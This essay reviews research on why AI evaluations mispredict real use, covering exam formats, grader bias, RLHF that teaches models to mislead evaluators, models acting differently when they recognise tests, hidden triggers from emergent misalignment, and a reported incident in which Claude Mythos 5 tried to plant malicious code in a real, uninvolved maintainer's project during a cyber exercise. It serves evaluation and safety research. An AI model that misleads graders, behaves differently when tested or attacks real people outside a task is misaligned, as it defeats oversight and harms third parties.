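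One test isolated the effect of having to choose one of four letters by running the same asthma emergency 25 times as multiple choice and 25 times with free-text answers. GPT-5.2 chose the emergency option 4 times and Gemini 3.1 Pro never did, but both recommended emergency care all 25 times in their own words. The two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

So an exam format can make a model look worse or better than it would perform in use. The size of that error is hard to estimate from this experiment. The researchers wrote the patient-style messages themselves, each was a single turn, and other models graded the free-text replies. When they gradually removed the exam instructions from Ramaswamy and colleagues' original prompts, some results improved and others got worse, depending on the model and the case. They also tested only general models and had no access to ChatGPT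 Health.

### Newer systems with real people

Repeating the Oxford design with a new model would be the most direct check, but a few studies come close. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Rittner and Wulczyn, 2026) reports on 100 patients who chatted with AMIE, Google's medical system, up to five days before an urgent care appointment. The patients had real symptoms, and AMIE asked them questions to take a medical history. Eight weeks later, the researchers checked the patients' records. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses had included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, and its top three had included it in 75%.

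This is encouraging evidence that a system designed to ask questions can recover much of what patients would otherwise omit. It matches the second row of the Oxford table because it measures what the system suggested, not what patients concluded on their own. The trial had no comparison group, and its patients had already decided to see a doctor. The percentages from the two studies are not directly comparable, because the Oxford researchers accepted any condition on a list, while Brodeur and colleagues looked for one final diagnosis.

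*Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) tested another system that asks for context. The 130 participants brought their own health questions. They preferred the system to the model it was based on and rated it more helpful and relevant. These ratings are impressions, so they don't show whether the participants reached better conclusions.

A much larger trial comes closer to the Oxford design. *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* enrolled 6,360 people and finished in July 2025. According to Veeva's listing, each participant reads one of 48 short cases, makes an initial guess, and then revises it using either DeepSeek or a search engine. The researchers also planned to compare the participants with DeepSeek alone and with doctors. Because each person answers twice, the researchers can measure how much the chatbot changed that person's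 judgement, which the Oxford trial could only estimate by comparing groups.

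## Whether graders measure results or impressions

Even if the pharmacy rewrites its test questions to read like customers' own messages, someone still has to decide which answers are good. If the grader records impressions instead of outcomes, the score can only predict how helpful future answers will seem.

### Telling an outcome from an impression

A model writes a mathematical proof in clear steps and standard notation, but one step divides by a quantity that could be zero. A hurried reader will probably accept the proof, but it is invalid, and a program that checks every step would reject it.

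A reply can also make a poor impression but lead to a good result. A customer describes a painful band of blisters on one side of the chest, and the model replies, "Probably shingles. See a doctor today." If the diagnosis is right, this is good advice, because shingles treatment works best when it starts early. A grader who values warmth and explanation might still give it a low mark. That mark is a mistake if the pharmacy only wants correct diagnoses, but if it wants customers to see a doctor, the curtness could matter, because people may ignore advice they don't understand or trust. In the Oxford trial, many participants left the model's correct suggestions out of their final answers.

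Sometimes the impression is part of the outcome. If someone writes that their dog died this morning and the model tries to console them, the reply is meant to make them feel better. Only that person's feelings count, because a stranger who thinks the reply sounds consoling is guessing how someone else feels. But a reply that soothes a customer with chest pain has failed if the customer needed an ambulance, so evaluators have to decide what an answer is for before they grade it.

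### Ratings that follow expectations

In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) tested how much people's ratings depend on what they read about a model beforehand. The study included a weak, a middling and a strong model from both OpenAI and Anthropic, and each of the 162 participants used one of the six. Before using it, participants saw a page introducing a model from the same company, with its name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. A third of them read about the model they were about to use, another third about a stronger one, and the rest about a weaker one.

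The participants then worked with the model on three tasks: recreating a target image, drafting a message for a job application and inventing funny acronyms. Before and after the session, they rated the model's usefulness and ease of use on a 5-point scale and its intelligence on a 7-point scale. GPT-5 scored the finished work against a rubric, a written set of marking criteria.

The page changed people's opinions before they had used the model. Those who read about a stronger model rated its intelligence at 5.46 on average, compared with 4.79 for those who read about a weaker one. Using the model narrowed the gap but did not close it. The quality of the work rose by 0.44 standard deviations with each step up in the model's true strength, while more flattering descriptions had no statistically significant effect on it.

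The researchers then looked for what predicted the change in each person's ratings between the start and the end.

| Predictor | Change in rated usefulness and ease of use | Change in rated intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the finished work | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| Gain in confidence in working with the model | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| How far the model met expectations | 0.47 | 0.50 |

A coefficient of 0.47 means that people who were one standard deviation higher on the predictor raised their ratings by 0.47 standard deviations more. The coefficients for confidence and expectations were statistically significant, but those for quality were not.

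These coefficients describe changes in ratings, not the final ratings. The strong result for expectations is unsurprising, because someone who says a model beat their expectations will think better of it than before. The weak result for quality is more informative. The experiment varied the true and advertised strength independently, so people who judged accurately should have raised their ratings after good work and lowered them after bad work.

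Even so, a modest link with quality remains possible. With 162 participants, each quality coefficient has a margin of error of about 0.15. GPT-5's scores were also a noisy measure of quality, and noise tends to hide real relationships. They correlated at only about 0.30 with human raters' scores, although the human raters agreed with one another no better.

Morabito and colleagues extend their conclusion to public leaderboards based on users' preferences. Chatbot Arena, the best known of these, hides the models' names until people vote, which should remove much of the effect unless voters recognise a model by its style. The experiment applies more directly to satisfaction surveys and to ratings given inside a product whose name people know.

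Expectations can influence model graders too. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) had a model check AI-written briefs against company filings. When the prompt gave the writer's true error rate, the reviewer caught every wrong figure. When the prompt made the writer sound ten times as reliable as it was, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief, and 22.5% of the briefs still contained a wrong figure after review. The experiment used only one reviewing model, and its prompt set explicit costs for checking and for missed errors, so other graders may react less strongly.

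### Training that rewards looking right

Impressions matter even more when developers train models on them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those judgements, and the first model learns to produce answers that the second scores highly. If people sometimes approve wrong answers, the first model can improve its score by making wrong answers more convincing.

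*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens under ordinary training. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and evaluators had three minutes to decide whether the choice was right. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to test it. The evaluators judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which.

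| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, rewarded by a model of Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, rewarded by a model of judgements on this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, rewarded for passing two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

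Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. After training, the question-answering models invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers and defended them with more consistent arguments. The programming model wrote faulty programs that were harder to read but passed the few simple tests that evaluators usually tried. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often, so the flawed reward probably caused both problems.

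The models were small even for 2024, and the evaluators had three minutes to read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (several thousand words), which few people could do. Even before RLHF, they misjudged the answers more than 40% of the time, when guessing would have been wrong 50% of the time. The result is therefore most relevant to work that graders don't have time to check properly. A pharmacist who looks up each dose in the leaflet would be much harder to mislead.

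### When programmers felt faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, 2025) compared developers' impressions of their own speed with the time they took. The researchers recruited 16 developers to complete 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI tools. The developers expected the tools to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they believed the tools had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

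Lijo reanalysed the public data and found a slowdown of 19% or 24%, depending on how the times are averaged. Each task was done only once, either with or without AI, so the data cannot show how often the tools helped. AI could have saved time on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks.

The slowdown finding is also out of date. In February, METR (2026) reported on a second experiment, begun in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI seemed to cut working time by 18% for developers from the first study and by 4% for new ones, although both margins of error include no change. METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks they did not want to do without it. METR thinks AI probably speeds developers up now.

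These later results don't make the developers' earlier judgement correct. In early 2025, they had just done the work themselves and still got the direction of the effect wrong, so a company that surveyed them would have concluded that the tools were saving time.

### When code passed its tests

Automatic tests should avoid this problem, because they don't depend on anyone's opinion. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems in open-source software, runs tests on each model's solution. In a separate study published in March, METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 296 AI-written solutions. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each one.

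The maintainers rejected many AI solutions that had passed the tests. Some had untidy code, while others broke something else or did not fix the original problem. The maintainers also rejected 32% of a sample of human-written solutions that the projects had previously accepted. To allow for this strictness, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by the 68% that human solutions achieved, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted score of 50%. Even after the adjustment, about half of the AI solutions that passed the tests would not have been accepted.

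The gap between tests and reviews may affect how models rank as well as how high they score. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 of the 95 problems and Claude Opus 4 on 60, but METR found GPT-5's code quality substantially weaker than that of Anthropic's models.

Maintainers' decisions also depend partly on impressions, as their rejection of previously accepted code suggests. But some of their objections concerned bugs, which are failures regardless of a reviewer's opinion. The models also had only one attempt, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after comments. METR therefore concludes only that the benchmark score overstates how much of the models' code was ready to use, not that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code.

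### When clinical notes improved

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Kenya, has tested an AI tool against both expert ratings and patient outcomes. The tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to read clinicians' notes during a visit and warn of possible mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), a study by Penda and OpenAI, compared visits with and without the tool across 39,849 visits. Doctors who rated 5,666 of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with the tool. About a week after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

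The doctors judged the visits from the notes, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, so some of the improvement may have been in the record rather than the care. GPT-4.1 and another OpenAI model, o3, graded the records too, and found larger reductions in treatment errors than the doctors did, of 22% and 19%. The models may have used the same criteria for a good record as the tool, though the study did not test this.

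Patients' reactions were an even less reliable guide to the quality of treatment. Of the patients who received medicines that doctors considered inappropriate, 7.9% sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate medicines. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients were happier when they got the medicines they wanted, whether or not they needed them.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial with 9,691 patients. The trial assigned 103 clinical officers, who provide much of Kenya's primary care, to work with or without AI Consult. Experts reviewed 2,000 of the records and again found that the officers did better work with the tool. The odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high, and those of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as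 high.

Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. Clinics contributed unequal numbers of patients to the two groups (one saw 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without it), so the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinical officers. After adjustment, the odds of failure were 0.77 times as high with the tool, with a 95% interval of 0.55 to 1.08. The tool may have reduced failures, but the trial did not establish this.

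The experts' ratings may still be right despite this result. The estimates range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, so a worthwhile benefit is still possible. About 98% of patients avoided treatment failure without the tool, which left little room for improvement. Clinicians also did not always follow good advice. Experts judged 92% of a sample of the tool's most urgent warnings to be mostly or completely safe and appropriate, but the clinical officers fully followed only 19.5% of them.

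### Models that grade models

Evaluators increasingly use models as graders because models are fast and cheap, but a model may favour its own text. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) asked three models to compare news summaries, and all three tended to prefer their own. GPT-4 could also distinguish its summaries from those written by people and other models with 73.5% accuracy. When the researchers trained models further to change how well they recognised their own text, the models that recognised it better also preferred it more. The researchers proposed that recognition causes the preference.

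A model could also prefer its own text without recognising it, simply because the wording is familiar. Researchers measure familiarity with perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text predictable:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ).

Here n is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the text, and pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to token i, given the tokens before it. If the model gives every token a probability of 1/4, the perplexity is 4. A model writes by choosing tokens to which it gives high probability, so its own text usually has low perplexity. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier evidence that model graders give higher scores to text with lower perplexity.

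Familiar wording might also explain why some graders favour related models, which often have similar training. Spiliopoulou and colleagues collected human ratings of 5,364 answers from nine models, then had the same models grade the answers. After adjusting for the human ratings, they estimated how much each model favoured its own answers and those of other models in its family. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured both. Llama 3 8B scored its own answers lower than their quality justified.

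However, much of the earlier evidence for self-preference has a simpler explanation. A model that got a question wrong often struggles to judge answers to it. If it guesses, it will pick its own wrong answer about half the time, and many studies would count those choices as self-preference.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated the two explanations by replacing the grader's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Their measure is

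self-preference = P(vote for own wrong answer) − P(vote for another model's wrong answer).

On MMLU, Llama 3.1 8B voted for its own wrong answers 35.5% of the time, only 0.3 points more often than it voted for other models' wrong answers when they competed against the same alternative. Llama 3.3 70B voted for its own wrong answers 65.4% of the time, and the difference was 23.3 points.

Roytburg and colleagues repeated the experiments of four earlier studies with this control. Only 51% of the earlier findings remained statistically significant, and graders' uncertainty explained 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average. In the news-summary experiments, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 no longer showed any preference for their own work. Some self-preference remained elsewhere, especially among larger models.

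The control compares a grader's own text only with other models' text. If a grader favors the familiar wording that models share, the subtraction removes that preference from the measurement, even though the preference could still distort a comparison with text written by people. A vote for a wrong answer also inflates the score whatever its cause, so the correction matters most for choosing a remedy. Hiding who wrote an answer may help against self-preference, but a grader that cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones needs an answer key or a more capable replacement.

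### When similar models write the questions and grade the answers

Errors in choosing questions and in grading can multiply. Suppose 40% of the pharmacy's customers leave out a fact that the model needs, and the model fails to ask for it half the time. It then gives unsafe answers to 20% of messages because of the missing fact.

The pharmacy asks a second model to write the test, and only 5% of the questions it writes leave out a necessary fact. The model under test fails on half of these, or 2.5% of the whole test. A third model, similar to the second, grades the answers and catches only one in ten of these failures, because it rarely notices missing facts. The table shows how many such failures the pharmacy would record under each arrangement.

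| Source of the questions | A careful pharmacist grades | A similar model grades |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' real messages | 20% | 2% |
| Model-written questions | 2.5% | 0.25% |

The model-written questions miss seven-eighths of the failures, and the model grader misses nine-tenths of the rest. Together, they make the problem look one-eightieth of its actual size. Replacing only the questions or only the grader still leaves a large underestimate.

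The numbers are invented, but the multiplication only requires the writer and the grader to miss the same thing, even if the grader doesn't prefer its own text. Using models from different companies may help if they have different weaknesses, but not if both learned from the same kind of tidy exam questions. Using models to play the customers as well can add to the problem, since simulated users tend to rate agents more generously than people do.

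### When a rating can stand for an outcome

Medical researchers also have to decide when a quick measurement can replace a slow one. A trial of a heart drug might measure blood pressure instead of waiting years to count heart attacks. Blood pressure is then a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for the result patients care about.

A plausible surrogate can improve while the outcome it stands for gets worse. In the late 1980s, a large American trial tested drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats in heart attack survivors. Irregular heartbeats were known to predict death, and the drugs suppressed them, but death rates were higher with two of the drugs than with a placebo.

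Treatments that improve a surrogate must therefore also improve the outcome, because predicting which patients will do badly is not enough. Similarly, changes to an AI model that raise its rating must also make its answers better. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, evaluators' judgements correlated with correctness at 0.49 across individual programs, so they were somewhat useful for telling good programs from bad ones. But RLHF raised approval by 14.3 points with almost no gain in correctness, so approval was a poor surrogate for comparing the model before and after training.

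Suppose evaluators measured both ratings and outcomes for many pairs of model versions. They could then fit a line,

gain in outcome ≈ b × gain in rating,

and measure how far its predictions usually miss. If b is 0.5 and the predictions are accurate to within 4 points, a new version needs a rating gain of more than 8 points before anyone can be confident that its outcomes are better at all. The Penda trial provides only one such comparison, and its estimate of the outcome is too imprecise to settle the value of b.

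Automatic checks need the same scrutiny, because passing a test is also a proxy for working software. METR's maintainers found that tests can accept bad code. OpenAI points out that programmers often write tests to confirm one particular change, so the tests may also reject a different solution that works equally well. METR found this second kind of mistake in 1 of 27 problems in a small check, so accepting inadequate code was the larger issue there.

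Expert ratings and careful rubrics can perform better than casual impressions. In the experiment with misdescribed models, GPT-5's rubric scores rose with the models' true strength and were not significantly affected by how the models were described. METR's maintainers found functional faults that automatic tests had missed. These results don't prove that a rubric will predict outcomes in a pharmacy, but they are reasons to test one before dismissing it.

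Anecdotes are weak evidence that a rating predicts harm. During Korom and colleagues' study, Penda recorded five safety incidents in the group without access to AI Consult. The tool was running silently, and in three of the five incidents it produced urgent warnings that might have prevented the problem if clinicians had seen them. But about 40% of all visits in that group ended with an urgent warning, so we would expect warnings in about two of the five incidents even if warnings were unrelated to harm.

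The strongest argument for using ratings is that outcomes can be slow, expensive and noisy to measure. Agweyu and colleagues report that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in rare events such as deaths and hospital admissions. By the time a trial that large finished, clinics would probably be using a different model. Epocrates, a medical reference service, concludes that future trials may have to rely on combined measures or on the quality of care instead.

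The difficulty is much smaller for some tasks. The pharmacy can check a dose against the leaflet in a minute, so it doesn't need to rely on how convincing the answer sounds. For tasks without such a check, it could use ratings that have predicted outcomes in similar work. If a developer began training models to get high ratings, the pharmacy would need to check again whether the ratings still predict outcomes, because the training could raise them without improving the answers.

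## Behaviour that depends on whether an input looks like a test

Even a carefully graded score doesn't reliably predict a model's behaviour outside the test if the model behaves differently while being tested. Test recognition, often called evaluation awareness, is a model's ability to tell that an input comes from an evaluation. A model can recognise a test without having a list of its questions. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) mentions clues that earlier researchers identified, such as testing terminology, a tool for submitting answers and an unusually formal conversation.

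If a model recognises tests, ordinary evaluations are built in a way that leaves out inputs that do not look like tests. Suppose the pharmacy's model fails on 1% of the messages it recognises as tests and 10% of all others. It recognises 90% of the test questions and mistakes 5% of customers' messages for tests. Its failure rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9% in the test and 0.05 × 1% + 0.95 × 10% ≈ 9.6% in use. If the staff write another 5,000 questions in the same way, they will get a more precise estimate of the failure rate in the test, but not of the rate in use.

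Whether an input looks like a test depends on the model as well as the text. A newer model may recognise test items that an older one treated as ordinary requests, so an evaluation can lose coverage even if its questions stay the same.

### Four claims that need separate evidence

People who say that a model "knows it is being tested" may mean any of these:

- *It can tell.* When someone asks whether an input comes from a test, the model answers correctly more often than chance.
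- *It represents the difference.* The model's internal activity differs between tests and real use.
- *It mentions the difference.* The model writes, without being asked, that it may be in a test.
- *It acts on the difference.* The model would have handled the same request differently if it had not looked like a test.

Only the last of these makes a score misleading, and evidence for the others does not establish the last one. A model that correctly identifies a test when asked directly may not have recognised it while working on the original task, because the question may have suggested the idea.

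A model's remarks about being tested are the easiest sign of recognition to count, and evaluators have a second model search its written reasoning for them. But Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* that these counts are only a lower bound on recognition. They cite results from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, on two versions of Anthropic's Claude. When asked after a conversation, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of evaluations and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. The rate of spontaneous mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3% over the same two versions, so an evaluator who counted only mentions would have concluded that recognition was declining.

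To study silent recognition, Donnelly and colleagues trained the open model Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation, without mentioning this in its reasoning. The sign appeared in 99.7% of answers to MMLU questions, 5.0% of answers to the harmful requests in HarmBench and 14.8% of answers to real users' messages. When the researchers told the model in the system prompt that the conversation was an evaluation, the HarmBench figure rose to 94.3%. The model therefore seems to recognise exam questions far more readily than HarmBench requests. However, its training examples paired the sign with benchmark prompts, so the sign may partly mark a familiar question format.

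### Reading recognition from a model's internal activity

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Nguyen and colleagues looked for a pattern in these numbers that separates tests from real use in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. They averaged the activations from testing contexts, subtracted the average from deployment contexts, and scaled the result to a standard length. This gave a direction v. They then scored each new prompt by how far its activations pointed that way:

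score = (1/T) × Σ aₜ · v,

where T is the number of tokens and aₜ is the list of activations for token t. A tool of this kind is called a linear probe.

Given one random test prompt and one random deployment prompt, the probe scored the test prompt as more test-like 81.6% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, a rule based on prompt length 58.4%, and a rule based on special characters 59.8%. In four collections of prompts for testing deception, the probe classified 37%, 81%, 94% and 100% of the prompts as test-like.

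These results show that Llama's activations contain information about whether a prompt comes from a test, but not that the model uses this information. The probe may partly detect exam style, since the prompts it classified as tests often had more structure or formatting, and real users' maths questions got test-like scores when they resembled benchmark items.

Nguyen and colleagues also tried to use the probe to change the model's behaviour. They told the model to do badly on questions about hazardous knowledge, which cut its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Adding the probe's direction to the activations recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy, while adding a note about deployment to the end of the prompt recovered 83%, which would bring accuracy to about 51%. So a direction that distinguishes tests well can have little effect on what the model does. Because the researchers told the model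 to do badly, the experiment isn't evidence that Llama hides its abilities on its own.

In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) repeated the probing on six open models from four families. Each model had at least one layer where the probe separated tests from real messages reasonably well, scoring above 70% on the same scale. Yet when the models answered 1,000 prompts from an honesty benchmark, at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign that the model had recognised a test.

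Across individual prompts, the correlation between the probe's score and the model's mentions of tests stayed below 0.19. This is weak evidence that the two measures are unrelated, because mentions were too rare for the correlation to be high. Even with perfect agreement, it would have reached only about 0.41 for the model that mentioned tests most and 0.07 for the one that mentioned them least. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction did produce more mentions, so the two measures have some connection.

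Evaluators would most like to detect silent recognition in a single conversation. Donnelly and colleagues tested ten probes and two other families of methods on their specially trained model, using the section sign as the correct answer. None consistently beat chance.

### Whether recognition changes what a model does

*The Prompt Is the Tell, Not the Reasoning Trace* measured how often six models refused prompts that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had labelled as tests or as ordinary use. All six refused more of the prompts labelled as tests, by 7.5 to 13 percentage points. The difference remained statistically significant for five of them after a correction for multiple comparisons. Mentions of testing in the models' reasoning did not reliably predict these shifts.

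The comparison is seriously confounded because the two groups of prompts also differ in content. For example, 15% of the test prompts and 5% of the ordinary ones might ask for something dangerous. A model that refuses every dangerous request and nothing else would then refuse 10 percentage points more often in the test, even if it could not recognise tests.

Comparing responses that mention a test with those that don't has a similar problem. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) found a refusal rate of 63.3% in responses that spontaneously mentioned a test and 36.3% in the rest, but a blatantly harmful request may make a model both suspect a test and refuse. The paper also used responses that began with prewritten remarks about being in a test. Remarks about a capabilities test generally led to fewer refusals than remarks about a safety test, so the kind of test a model identifies also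 matters.

*Evaluation Awareness Beyond English (2026)* tested four models in six languages. It kept each request identical and changed only a short note in front of it, so the content of the request can't explain a change in refusals. The table shows how much the refusal rate rose above the rate with a note describing ordinary deployment.

| Note in front of the request | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
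|---|---|---|
| A plain statement that this is a scored safety evaluation | +13.8 points | +3.9 points |
| The same information as a machine-style tag | +9.0 points | +3.0 points |

Since the requests were the same, the notes must have caused the difference. A model that reacts like this will look safer and slightly less helpful in a test it recognises than it is in use. But the experiment shows only how models respond when someone tells them about a test. They may respond less strongly, or differently, when the only clues are in the wording.

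The direction of the effect also varies between models. In *The Prompt Is the Tell*, an explicit statement about evaluation made Claude Opus refuse less often and Qwen3 refuse more often in three samples of prompts. Donnelly and colleagues review other mixed results. Schoen and colleagues found that adding or removing remarks about testing in models' reasoning changed how often the models took covert actions. Knecht and colleagues made similar edits in open models and found at most small effects.

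The evidence therefore suggests that some models behave differently because they recognise a test, at least when the test is obvious. It doesn't support a standard correction, such as subtracting 10 points from every safety score, because that would move some models' scores in the wrong direction.

### Misbehaviour tied to other features of the input

A model can also pass a test and misbehave in use without recognising that it is being tested. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models also gave dangerous medical advice and lied about facts in conversations unrelated to code. This effect, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces others, is called emergent misalignment. One proposed remedy is to mix the bad examples with plenty of good ones.

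Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested that remedy in *Conditional misalignment*. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, then asked eight open-ended questions, such as how to make money quickly, and collected 100 answers to each. They asked each question both on its own and with a system prompt that told the model to write its answer inside a Python template. The template did not require harmful content, but it resembled the insecure-code examples.

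| Share of insecure code in training | System prompt | Misaligned answers, GPT-4o | Misaligned answers, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every mixture up to 90% | None | below 0.4% | below 2.1% |
| 20% | Python template | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | Python template | 25.0% | 43.3% |

On the standard questions, the remedy seemed to have worked. With the template, the misbehaviour returned.

The topic of a prompt can also trigger misaligned behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When they changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to "I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7% of the answers were misaligned.

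Training on helpful conversations reduced misaligned answers but did not eliminate them. A GPT-4o model trained first on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations gave misaligned answers to 0.41% of questions with the Python template, about ten times its rate without the template. If answers were independent, a test of 500 questions with the template would still produce no misaligned answers about 13% of the time.

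Making the test more realistic would not help, because a natural conversation about road trips contains no trigger. The test would have to include inputs that resemble the bad training data, and to choose them the pharmacy would need training records that it cannot inspect. Dubiński and colleagues describe their set-up as small-scale and artificial, and they added the bad examples deliberately, so these rates are not estimates for commercial models.

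### The replay of a real incident

In July 2026, AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took actions beyond the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious case, it tried to get malicious code into a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the exercise. In its reasoning, the model described the maintainer as part of the simulation.

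In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested for AISI in October whether the model had made a factual mistake and would have stopped if it had known the truth. They took a summary of the run from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real, uninvolved person. Then they let the model continue, with a simulator in place of the real internet. They also asked the model, in separate copies of the conversation, what it thought about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

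The added information changed the model's answers but not its actions. With about four or more additions, it answered more than half the time that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. With all 16, it still went ahead with the attack in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

In Anthropic's own replays, the effect of the information depended on when the model received it. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that a warning about harm to real people, inserted before the attack began, cut the share of runs in which the model started it from 83% to 13%. After an attack had begun, evidence that the targets were real raised the share of runs in which the model stopped from 2% to only 5%. The two investigations are compatible, since AISI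 added its information when the model was already about to submit the malicious code.

The replay is strong evidence against the view that, as a general rule, models behave well when they believe the stakes are real. If that view were right, we could learn little about real use from misconduct in an obvious simulation. One objection is that the model's answers to direct questions may not reveal what it believed during the task, when it often called the maintainer simulated in its reasoning. But if the task itself pushes a model towards treating real people as simulated, the model may do the same in real use, so this objection doesn't show that it would behave well there.

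Järviniemi and colleagues found signs of such a push. For example, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, though human developers also use such files. Every clearly invalid argument they found, from any model, supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

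The researchers also ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios. Mythos 5 attempted to deliver malicious code to an uninvolved party in 60% of runs, its successor Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, and Claude Opus 5.5 in none. The newer Claude models also suspected much more often that they were in a test of alignment, meaning a test of whether they act as their developers intend. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in 2% of runs. The researchers could not determine how much of the fall in attempts came from better conduct rather than from better recognition of tests.

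GPT-5.5 also made no attempts, but its stated reasons were mostly practical obstacles, not harm or the limits of the exercise. Its record is therefore weak evidence that it would not attempt an attack when those obstacles are absent. These results all come from cybersecurity exercises, and Järviniemi and colleagues offer no evidence about how far the findings extend to other kinds of work.

### When recognition makes no difference

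A model may recognise that it is being tested and still behave as it would in use. For example, it could recognise every exam question and calculate doses the same way in the test and in use. A high recognition rate is therefore a reason to check a model's score, but not enough reason to discard it.

The most direct check is to send the same requests with and without clues that they come from a test. If the failure rates match closely, recognition isn't distorting the result. The evaluator must also confirm that the model notices the clues, since otherwise equal rates show nothing. Small samples won't do. If the failure rate is p in both versions, the number of independent requests needed in each version to rule out a difference larger than m is roughly

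n = 2p(1 − p) × (1.96/m)².

For a failure rate of 5% and a margin of one percentage point, n is about 3,650. Sending the same requests in both versions can reduce n if the model tends to fail on the same requests in each.

Another check is to build tests that the model cannot distinguish from real use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes a set-up whose transcripts none of the tested models could reliably tell apart from real deployment data. If a model behaves as well in such a set-up as in an obvious test of the same behaviour, recognising the test probably does not explain its good results. Evaluators can use replayed conversations with real users in the same way if they measure how often the model takes them for tests.

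This kind of evidence applies only to the behaviour that the evaluator compared. A model that calculates doses equally well in both versions might still refuse harmful requests more often when they look like a test.

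## Forecasts of model behaviour checked after release

Replaying real conversations also lets evaluators make forecasts they can check after release. If a new model replies badly to 2% of a random sample of real messages, 2% is a natural forecast of its failure rate in use, and the developer can later compare that forecast with the actual rate. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this at OpenAI for three successive releases and published the results in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* in June 2026.

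### Replaying real conversations

The method, called deployment simulation, has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, and discard the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and add any important ones to the list of behaviours to track.
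4. Have a grader model check the replies for each behaviour on the list. The share of replies that show a behaviour is the forecast of its rate.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

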